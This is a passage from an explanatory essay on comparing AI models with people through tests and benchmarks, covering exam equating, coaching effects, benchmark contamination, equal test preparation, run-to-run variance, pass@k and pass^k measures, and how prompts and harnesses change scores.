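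GPT-4's exam results give some reason to doubt that conclusion. On the bar exam, it scored at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice but at the 42nd on the written half. People who do well on one half usually do well on the other. Its results on other exams that OpenAI reported were also uneven, and in Advanced Placement English Literature it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. These results suggest that one overall percentile was a poor summary of what GPT-4 could do. They don't prove that invariance fails, since people can also be much better at some things than others, and the marking of the bar essays was doubtful.

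Sühr and colleagues don't object to using benchmarks to rank models. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same. But such rankings are dependable only when the models have learned from the same data. People and language models learn from very different material, so a model's lead over people on one task may disappear on another.

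### The case for a shared scale

Supporters of human tests have an answer to some of these objections. Bringsjord's Psychometric AI requires a system to do well on all established tests of mental ability, and success on that scale would be hard to dismiss as a narrow trick. In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, offered to assemble a set of intelligence tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. He would count a program as truly intelligent only if it could handle types of question its programmers had not seen beforehand.

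In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that a very simple program had already beaten the average human score of 100 on some IQ tests. The program was part of a third-year undergraduate project in 2003 and had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words.

The program relied on IQ tests reusing a few question formats. It recognised questions about missing numbers or letters and tried a series of standard rules. For 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find that each number is 3 more than the last and answer 19. For 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, the gaps are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the next gap is 32 and the answer is 65. It used the word list for questions where the same letters had to complete two or more words. For formats it couldn't handle, the researchers gave it the average score it would get by guessing.

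A person who scores 100 on an IQ test can also hold a conversation, follow directions and learn a new game. IQ test designers assume that test takers can do these things, but the program could do none of them.

Detterman could have chosen questions that the program would fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought this would turn the test into a kind of CAPTCHA, the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated programs. Testers would have to keep replacing the questions as programs improved, and the questions would show only how people differ from the latest machines. They also argued that there is no average machine to compare others with, because a programmer can build a machine that solves hard items and fails easy ones.

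Hernández-Orallo had already tried to avoid relying on human norms. His C-test used number and letter series, and he calculated the difficulty of each from the length of the shortest program that could produce it. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ scores, yet the 960-line program did slightly better than people on this test too. Defining difficulty mathematically removed the need for a human reference group but did not make the test a good measure of general intelligence.

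This example is a strong objection to drawing broad conclusions from one IQ score. It is a weaker objection to Bringsjord's demand for success on every test, because the program would have failed badly by that standard. It also applies less directly to today's language models, which can hold a conversation and follow directions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo themselves considered IQ tests a much better guide for AI than chess or quiz shows, and they aimed for a universal test for people, animals and machines.

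The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wants a shared scale for AI and people because governments need to know which human skills AI can match in order to plan education and training. In one OECD project, experts judged how well AI could answer questions from three areas of the organisation's international survey of adult skills. Adults in many countries had already answered these questions, so the judgements could show roughly how AI compared with the workforce.

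In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for a later OECD project, Hernández-Orallo advises against simply giving human tests to AI. His reasons include the lack of measurement invariance and developers' ability to build a system for one particular test. He instead proposes comparing people and machines on 14 broad abilities, such as planning, navigation and understanding other minds. He treats two abilities as separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other, even if they nearly always go together in people.

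New tests should ideally have scales that don't depend on any population. Until such tests exist, Hernández-Orallo suggests reporting where an AI falls in the whole distribution of human scores. He considers the human average a misleading threshold for "human-level performance". But percentiles depend on how much people's scores vary. If nearly everyone scores between 95 and 99 on an easy test, a model that scores 94 ranks near the bottom, even though it is at most five points behind most people.

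*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes collecting those human scores from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The participants would take the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, examples and tools. This plan would fix many faults of the baselines described above, but it wouldn't suit every benchmark, since such a sample would probably do badly on MMLU's professional questions.

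Such a comparison can be useful even without measurement invariance. If a model reads train timetables more accurately than 80 percent of a representative sample, a traveller has a good reason to ask it about trains. The result is weaker evidence that the model would beat most people at reading a rental contract. People who are good at one of these tasks may well be good at the other, but testers would have to check whether the same is true of models.

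## Secret questions, practice and coaching

A comparison of scores is also misleading if one of the test-takers has seen the questions before. Ayres could only warn that his spelling list would lose its value once children had practised it. To prevent this, exam boards now keep each paper sealed until the exam starts, collect the copies afterwards and write a parallel form for the next sitting. Once a board publishes an old paper for practice, it stops using those questions in real exams.

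### Putting two papers on one scale

A new paper is rarely exactly as hard as the old one, so a mark of 18 this year may be worth more than a mark of 18 last year. Equating is the procedure for converting scores on one form into scores on another. A simple version uses this formula:

y = μ_A + (σ_A/σ_B)(x − μ_B)

x is a score on form B and y is the equivalent score on form A. The averages (μ) and standard deviations (σ) come from two equally able groups who each took one form, or from one group who took both. Suppose candidates average 20 marks on form A and 18 on form B, with a standard deviation of 5 on each. A score of 18 on form B is then equivalent to 20 on form A.

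The US Civil Service Commission equated its forms this way in the 1970s, for an exam taken by recent graduates who wanted government jobs. As Wing explains in *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* (1980), candidates took five scored parts and a sixth that didn't count. The commission used 15 or more versions of the sixth part at each sitting and assigned them at random. Some versions had the same type of questions as one of the scored parts, but from another form, so a random group of candidates took, say, the number questions from both forms.

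In the first results, candidates usually did better on whichever form they took second. Either the first form was harder or taking it had been useful practice. Practice would distort the equating by making the second form look easier than it was. Wing separated the two effects by comparing candidates who had taken the forms in opposite orders. If practice adds p points and form A is d points harder than form B, candidates who start with A gain p + d on their second form and those who start with B gain p − d, so the average of the two gains is p.

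Data from 66,303 candidates confirmed that practice helped. It typically added a point or two out of 30 on number questions and on rule-based puzzles such as letter series, and less on vocabulary and general judgement. Over the whole exam, it added about five points out of 150, less than the standard error of a candidate's score. People who retook the SAT a year later gained 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations, though some of that gain presumably came from another year of school.

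### Scores in a coached school district

Those candidates had taken only one extra test, whereas a school can spend months preparing pupils for a particular test. Many American schools had a reason to do so by the 1980s, when states and districts began holding schools accountable for their scores. Scores rose in many places. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, investigated how much of such a rise was real by giving pupils tests their teachers had not prepared them for.

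They worked in a large, poor urban district, which they agreed not to name. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the typical school's score as a grade level. The national average for third-graders at that time of year was 3.7, or seven months into third grade.

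| Test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C in 1986, its last year in use | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year in use | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C again in 1990 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched from Test C to Test B in 1987, then recovered within four years. But on Test C, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. Some of the 1987 drop came from Test B's norms, which were more recent and harder to match. When the researchers applied similarly recent norms to Test C, the typical school scored about six months lower on it than on Test B, and one school scored more than three years lower.

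Reading fits the pattern less well. Reading scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months, but scores on the new test had barely recovered. By 1990 the typical school scored almost the same on both tests once the norms were comparable.

Pupils might simply have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the real one. Their scores were within a month of their official results. Lack of effort was therefore an unlikely explanation, and so was memorization, since the questions on the parallel form were new. (Practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small loss from either.)

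Another group took a test covering the same content as Test B in different formats, including open-ended questions. The new formats were harder, so the researchers used pupils in two other districts to equate the tests. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the coached district scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on Test B. Their preparation had carried over to new questions of the familiar kind, but only partly to other questions on the same subject.

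*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on coaching and inflated scores, objects that the evidence is thin and relies heavily on this one experiment, which identifies neither the district nor the tests. The objection is fair, because nobody else can check what happened there. The researchers did rule out a shift in the schools' ethnic make-up as an explanation, since it had hardly changed on average. They also had little choice about anonymity, since another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

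Chalkbeat's *Looking for the culprits behind tests' dropping standards* reports a comparison between New York's mathematics test and a separate national assessment. In 2007, 36 percent of pupils nationwide scored below the equivalent of New York's Level 3. By 2009 only 19 percent did, although national scores had hardly changed, so Level 3 had become easier to reach. Koretz thought coaching was the most likely cause but said he couldn't yet be certain.

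### How benchmarks lose their secrecy

Benchmark developers usually publish their questions and answer keys so that anyone can run the test and check it. Companies then train models on text from the web, where copies of both are available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarizes research on how this contamination happens. A model may train on the test questions themselves, on paraphrases of them, or on datasets other researchers derived from the benchmark.

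In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. A developer can search the training data for long runs of words from this problem and delete any matches. But this would miss a problem with the same calculation in different words, such as one about Maria, who writes three pages to each of two cousins every Monday and Thursday.

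Some developers therefore also search for similar meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about 5 million pairs, looking for identical wording, near-duplicates and the same underlying problem. Checking a large part of the web this thoroughly would take far more computation.

Deleting copies of test questions deals only with memorization. A model that has memorized James's problem can answer "624" but may fail if he has three friends. A model can also train on questions of the same type. After thousands of short word problems, it may have learned that the answer is a positive whole number and that it should use nearly every number in the text. It would then do well on new problems in the same style but worse on a real invoice with irrelevant figures, while a model that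 has learned arithmetic can handle both.

These kinds of learning overlap, because practising thousands of word problems also teaches some arithmetic, but different tests can help separate them. New questions of the same type reveal memorization, and questions in a different format reveal narrow practice. Koretz and colleagues used both methods to test schoolchildren, and AI researchers have since done much the same with models.

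### A thousand new arithmetic problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI created a parallel form of GSM8K called GSM1k. People wrote all 1,205 problems without help from a language model. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would give him a profit of $24. (It is $44.)

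The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which the team kept 1,205. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K also each scored about the same on both sets.

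The worst-affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. Leading models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the difference between two scores near 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of one or two points but is unlikely to explain a drop of 8.

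Even the models with large drops could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed copies of GSM8K from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

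Memorization was only part of the reason for the drops. A model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorized, and models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's questions tended to lose more points. But one model with a large drop assigned them fairly low probabilities, and the Llemma models, which had trained on a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. Some developers may have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

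These results are from 2024, when the best models already scored above 95 percent on GSM8K. They are good evidence that those models could do school arithmetic, but not that later models' scores on harder benchmarks are equally sound.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the second kind of preparation, practice on a type of question, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They don't consider it cheating, and developers do it openly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes choosing training documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions. The developer trains a small program to recognize the most similar documents and keeps the top tenth of the text.

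Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained later, when developers were starting to report such methods. Newer models might also do better because they used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, and C is the computing power used to train it. The constant r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models begin to do better than that, and α is how quickly accuracy rises beyond c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead when computing power is equal. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

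The researchers then trained every model further on the same practice questions, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. The extra training helped older models a great deal and newer ones much less, which suggests that the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

The researchers found further evidence by changing the test format. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option. The researchers also ran both in MMLU's format, which lists lettered options in the prompt, and ran MMLU in the format normally used for ARC and HellaSwag.

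| Benchmark | Gap when comparing the options' text | Gap with lettered options | Gap with lettered options after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |

Newer models lost most of their lead when the format changed, even though the questions stayed the same. If they had memorized the answers, they should have kept much of that lead, so they were probably better at multiple choice without knowing much more.

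The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret, because the older models may have caught up partly by learning mathematics from the 600,000 solved problems they were trained on. The practice questions for MMLU were largely reading comprehension and can't have taught the models much law or chemistry.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, also found that the choice of practice material has a large effect on scores. One small model's score on 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 examples it had practised on.

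Their alternative needs only one solved example, which teaches the model the format. The model then answers the benchmark's own questions repeatedly, without the answer key, and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. Although the models practiced on test questions, they did almost equally well on questions left out of the practice.

In published results, versions of a Qwen mathematics model with extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. The gap nearly vanished after the original and the retrained versions all went through Wang and Heckel's procedure. One exception, a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Most of the extra training apparently made the model better at using abilities it already had, but this version seems to have learned something more.

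Schools have long used milder forms of equal preparation, such as Thorndike's practice sheet and books of old SAT papers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their proposal to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

### Rankings without trustworthy scores

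Moritz Hardt, who worked on the study of test preparation, has also defended benchmarks. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away, but they put it online and competed on it for years. This should have made the data useless, yet the field made real progress.

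Hardt explains that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are wrong. If familiarity with a benchmark adds 5 points to every model's score, for example, the ranking doesn't change. In image recognition, models ranked largely the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot from messy web images, to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

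But those image models had trained on the same data. Language models train on different and mostly secret collections, so familiarity with the test questions may add 8 points to one model's score and nothing to another's. In that case, a model that scores 80 percent on the test but would score 72 on new questions ranks above a better model that would score 76 on both.

Hardt accepts this and proposes equal preparation as the remedy. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried it with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agreed. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with equal preparation, which means that, ignoring ties, the share of pairs two benchmarks ranked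 in the same order rose on average from about 76 percent to 88 percent.

None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. The method also requires training each model separately for each benchmark, which outsiders can rarely do with a company's private model. And because it measures what a model could do after more training, a chatbot's present score is more useful to someone who wants to use it now.

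Many leaderboards now combine several tasks, and Hardt's essay also describes how a combined ranking can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose model A beats model B on one task, B beats A on another, and the leaderboard averages their ranks, so they tie. If a weak model is then added and places between them on the first task and last on the second, A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 2. A now ranks above B, although neither model has changed.

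People may also no longer be able to mark the best models' answers. Other models can help, but they tend to favour their own answers. When the model being tested is at least as good as the model judging it, even the best statistical correction only cuts the number of human-marked answers needed by about half. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt now thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

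### Private, renewed and unsolved questions

The closest equivalent to a sealed exam paper is a private question set. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95 percent. But to test a company's private model, they had to send it the questions over the internet. They thought companies probably didn't train on questions sent this way, but they held back a few extra problems in case the main set leaked.

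Private questions also make mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could audit MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and answers were public. With a private set, they have to trust the organization that runs it, which is a particular problem if that organization also sells services to the companies it tests. Independent auditors could inspect the questions confidentially, though each new reader adds some risk of a leak.

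Even a secret set of questions becomes less reliable if developers can test on it repeatedly. Suppose a company tests 100 equally good versions of a model on 1,205 questions and reports only the best score. If each version would score 80 percent on average and chance affects each score independently, the best will score about 83 percent. Examiners can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts.

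Developers can keep writing new questions instead of keeping one set secret. The news benchmark used one day's events in April 2026, which no model could have trained on beforehand. For mathematics, a program can generate a new version of a problem for every test, for example by changing the number of pages James writes from three to five. This takes little effort and can be completely open. But, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it covers only a tiny part of the subject, and a model could learn the template.

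New questions written by people cover a wider range of material but take more work to check. GSM1k's team discarded more than 40 percent of the problems it commissioned. When questions are replaced regularly, scores must also be equated, or adjusted for differences in difficulty. Otherwise, a higher score may only mean that the new questions were easier. Developers can compare difficulty by running the same models on the old and new sets, but the new questions will seem harder than they are if the models have already trained on the old ones.

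A third approach is to use questions that nobody has answered, so there is no answer key to leak. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept popular ones that had gone at least two years without an answer, used models to remove unclear or easy ones, and had people choose the final 500. The subjects range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction novel. All the questions are public, and a correct answer is useful to the person who asked.

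Checking the answers takes the most work. Nie and colleagues first have models look for errors, often several times, and then ask human experts to examine the answers that pass. In 2025 the best model passed the automatic check on 15 percent of the questions, but the check makes many mistakes, so this figure does not measure the model's accuracy. Experts had confirmed only some of the answers that passed. The team had also tested its automatic checks on Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key contains disputed answers.

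Some of the questions may have answers elsewhere that nobody posted on the site. Once experts confirm and publish an answer, later models can train on it. Nie and colleagues then have to replace the question, and have more than 7,000 candidates in reserve.

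## The test-taker as one person doing their best

Exam boards control what candidates know before an exam by keeping the questions secret, and they also control the sitting. Everyone gets the same instructions and time, and an invigilator checks that the right person is in each seat. Candidates have their own reasons to try hard, and the board usually accepts the mark from one sitting as a person's result. A language model can take the same test hundreds of times under different conditions, so its developers have to decide which score to publish.

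### Why a model's answers vary

Most of the variation is deliberate, because models draw tokens at random so that their replies vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this intentional randomness from implementation randomness, which comes from the computers that run the model.

An evaluator can remove the first kind by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even at this setting, GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), and Llama 3.1-8B did so less than a tenth of the time. Two different outputs can contain the same answer, so a multiple-choice score would vary less than these figures suggest.

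The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, so the result is 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

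Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that a model's answers to the same question can vary because servers process several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes from moment to moment and affects the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the result, as if a candidate's answers depended on how many other people were in the exam hall. A common explanation is that the parts of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order. The company says this is mostly wrong, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time. Engineers can rewrite the calculations so that the size of the batch makes no difference, but this can slow the server somewhat.

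In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues investigated when these small differences matter. They ran four open models on MMLU questions alongside varying numbers of other requests and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. A model that gives "B" a probability of 0.99 will therefore almost certainly choose it again, but if it gives "B" 0.48 and "C" 0.47, a small shift can reverse the choice. When a model reasons at length, one changed word early on can also change the final answer.

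People's marks vary too, but a person who gets the same question again may remember it. A model that starts a new conversation with no saved notes has no record of its last attempt. Testers can therefore repeat the same question and directly measure how much the model's marks vary.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI researchers use two measures to summarize repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

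pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A model with a 95 percent chance of success on each attempt has about an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴) of succeeding four times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts is more than 99.999 percent.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then estimate the two measures with formulas that appear in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) and *WRIT* (2026):

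pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose a model succeeds in four out of five runs, and k is 3. There are ten ways to choose three runs. All ten include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100 percent. Only four consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 40 percent. Researchers calculate both metrics for each task and average each one across tasks.

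Two models with the same ordinary score can do very differently on these measures, as in this imaginary test of 100 questions.

| Model | Average score on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 95% chance on every question | 95% | almost 100% | 81% |
| Always gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The second model is easier to work with, because a user can learn which questions to keep away from it.

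Real models fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran models eight times on each of its auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69 percent of single attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight attempts for only about 5 percent of tasks. Instead, it succeeded on all eight for 44 percent of tasks (pass^8) and at least once for 87 percent (pass@8), so its successes clustered by task, as successes did in METR's data.

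The same test shows that a single score can hide large differences in reliability. Kimi K3 succeeded on 29 percent of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 28 percent, but Gemini's pass^8 was 18 percent and Kimi's rounded to zero. Gemini could do a small set of tasks nearly every time, and Kimi could do almost none that consistently.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found a similar difference on 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9 percent, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20, with 46.9 percent. A buyer who looked only at single attempts would have underrated it for work that has to succeed every time.

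Consistency seems to be improving more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are generally more reliable than others, but that their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, though they generally did better on other measures, such as how well their confidence matched their results.

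The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends partly on whether someone can recognize a good answer. A programmer with reliable tests can generate eight versions of a program and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is a reasonable measure. Someone who gives a model the same kind of task every day and doesn't check the results needs a high pass^k. Pass@k is almost useless for multiple choice, because a program that guesses at random among four options has a 90 percent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

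AI researchers often call pass^k a measure of reliability, as *SWE Atlas* (2026) does for programming tasks. In psychometrics, reliability means only consistency, so a model that fails every question on every run has perfectly reliable scores, even though its pass^k is zero.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies pass^k to elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with pictures and some with text alone. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

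The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question, or seed, and three close variants. The variants change details such as the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying task. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. The models had no web search and could not run code.

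The top five models got between 96 and 98 percent of single attempts right, and scored 100 percent when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to get every variant right every time, their average fell to 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent by this standard.

The highest scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got 16 answers in a row right for about 70 percent of families. It did so for 92.4 percent, so most of its errors came from about ten families.

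Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that models often misjudged positions or directions in a picture or miscounted objects. The share is high partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58 percent) include an image. But more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture at the start.

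The exam does not measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that ordinary people could relate to it, and that a failure would be surprising. The filter was weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, since one error in 20 attempts was enough. It also used earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, newer models from the same companies may share some of the earlier models' weaknesses, so the questions are probably still harder for them than a random sample of easy questions.

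Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the top five models. The selection favoured the raters, because a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three out of four people got it right. If a person had a 90.8 percent chance on each of 16 questions and their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but 85.8 percent isn't obviously worse than what people would achieve under the same rule. The more useful finding is that models near the maximum on single attempts still differed a great deal in consistency.

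### The same conditions for everyone

Human candidates usually get identical instructions, and small differences in wording shouldn't matter much anyway. A pupil who can answer "What is 7 times 8?" can also answer "Multiply 7 by 8," but models respond less predictably to such changes in wording.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) separated the effect of changing a prompt from the effect of repeating it. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, scored 92.1 percent on single prompts from an instruction-following benchmark. It scored 85.6 percent when it had to succeed on ten repeats of the same prompt, and 71.0 percent when it had to succeed on ten slightly different prompts. Its score fell about three times as far with the changed prompts as with the repeats. Some of the new prompts may have been harder, since they varied the details of the request as well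 as its wording. But the drop is in line with GPT-4's bar exam results, where the choice of prompt changed the multiple-choice score by almost 9 points, and with the effects of reordering multiple-choice options.

Evaluators also decide how long a model can reason. In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum with the standard software set-up. With the set-up adapted to OpenAI's system, it scored at least 98.4 percent at both settings. Extra reasoning therefore made a large difference only with the standard set-up.

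The maximum setting cost about $26,000, compared with $48,000 for medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With people, extra time generally costs the examiner more. Giving every model the same budget would therefore not give them all the same time to think.

The software around a model, often called a harness or scaffold, gives the model its instructions, runs any tools it uses and returns the results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands, on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure bends under a load. Six models tried each task five times with each harness and five times by writing the program in one go.

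SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models compared with writing the program in one go, but pass^3 for only four of them. A harness can therefore help a model find a solution occasionally without making it more dependable. Neither harness was best for every model. Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher pass^3 with OpenHands, 78.8 percent compared with 77.1, but this difference means very little because, with 17 tasks and five runs of each, a single failure on a task the model otherwise always completed would lower its pass^3 by 3.5 points.

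Tools can matter as much as the harness. A model that can run code can count the letters in a typed sentence exactly, and one with web access can look up a fact it never learned. Neither tool would help much if the model misread a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues avoided multi-step tasks so that their results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness.

### Deciding who the test-taker is

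Every score above reflects both a model and its circumstances. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain that a model's reply depends on its parameters (or weights), its context (the text it has received so far), and the random draw of tokens.

Context alone can greatly change a model's score. Schulz and Scheuber describe a 2025 experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When a story about a traumatic event came before the questions, the score rose into the range for high anxiety, though the model's weights hadn't changed. Two testers can therefore get opposite results from the same model because of what came before the test. The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 was anxious, since a model that predicts text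 could give the answers that usually follow such a story.

Even a model's name does not fully identify it, because a company can update the model behind the name or run it with less precise arithmetic to save money. Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting such changes by comparing a service's replies over time, much as an invigilator checks a candidate's identity card.

Testing every model with the same basic software, as ARC Prize does in its standard set-up, makes companies' models easier to compare. But most people don't use a bare model. Someone buying a programming assistant needs to know how the whole product performs, including its harness and tools.

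Identical conditions can also be unfair. If every pupil takes a mathematics exam in English, the pupils who read English poorly will score lower for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Similarly, a prompt or harness developed with one company's model may not suit another's. Letting each company choose its own set-up solves that problem, but the result then partly measures how much work the company put into preparing for the test.

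The most sensible solution is to name the whole combination as the test-taker. *SWE Atlas* does this by reporting a separate score for each pairing of a model and a scaffold. Similarly, a mark in a calculator exam describes what a student can do with a calculator, which causes no confusion as long as everyone knows the rule. For a model, readers need to know details such as the exact version, prompt, reasoning setting, tools, harness and number of attempts. Benchmarks can then compare companies on a standard set-up and report results from each company's preferred set-up alongside.

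### Maximum and typical performance

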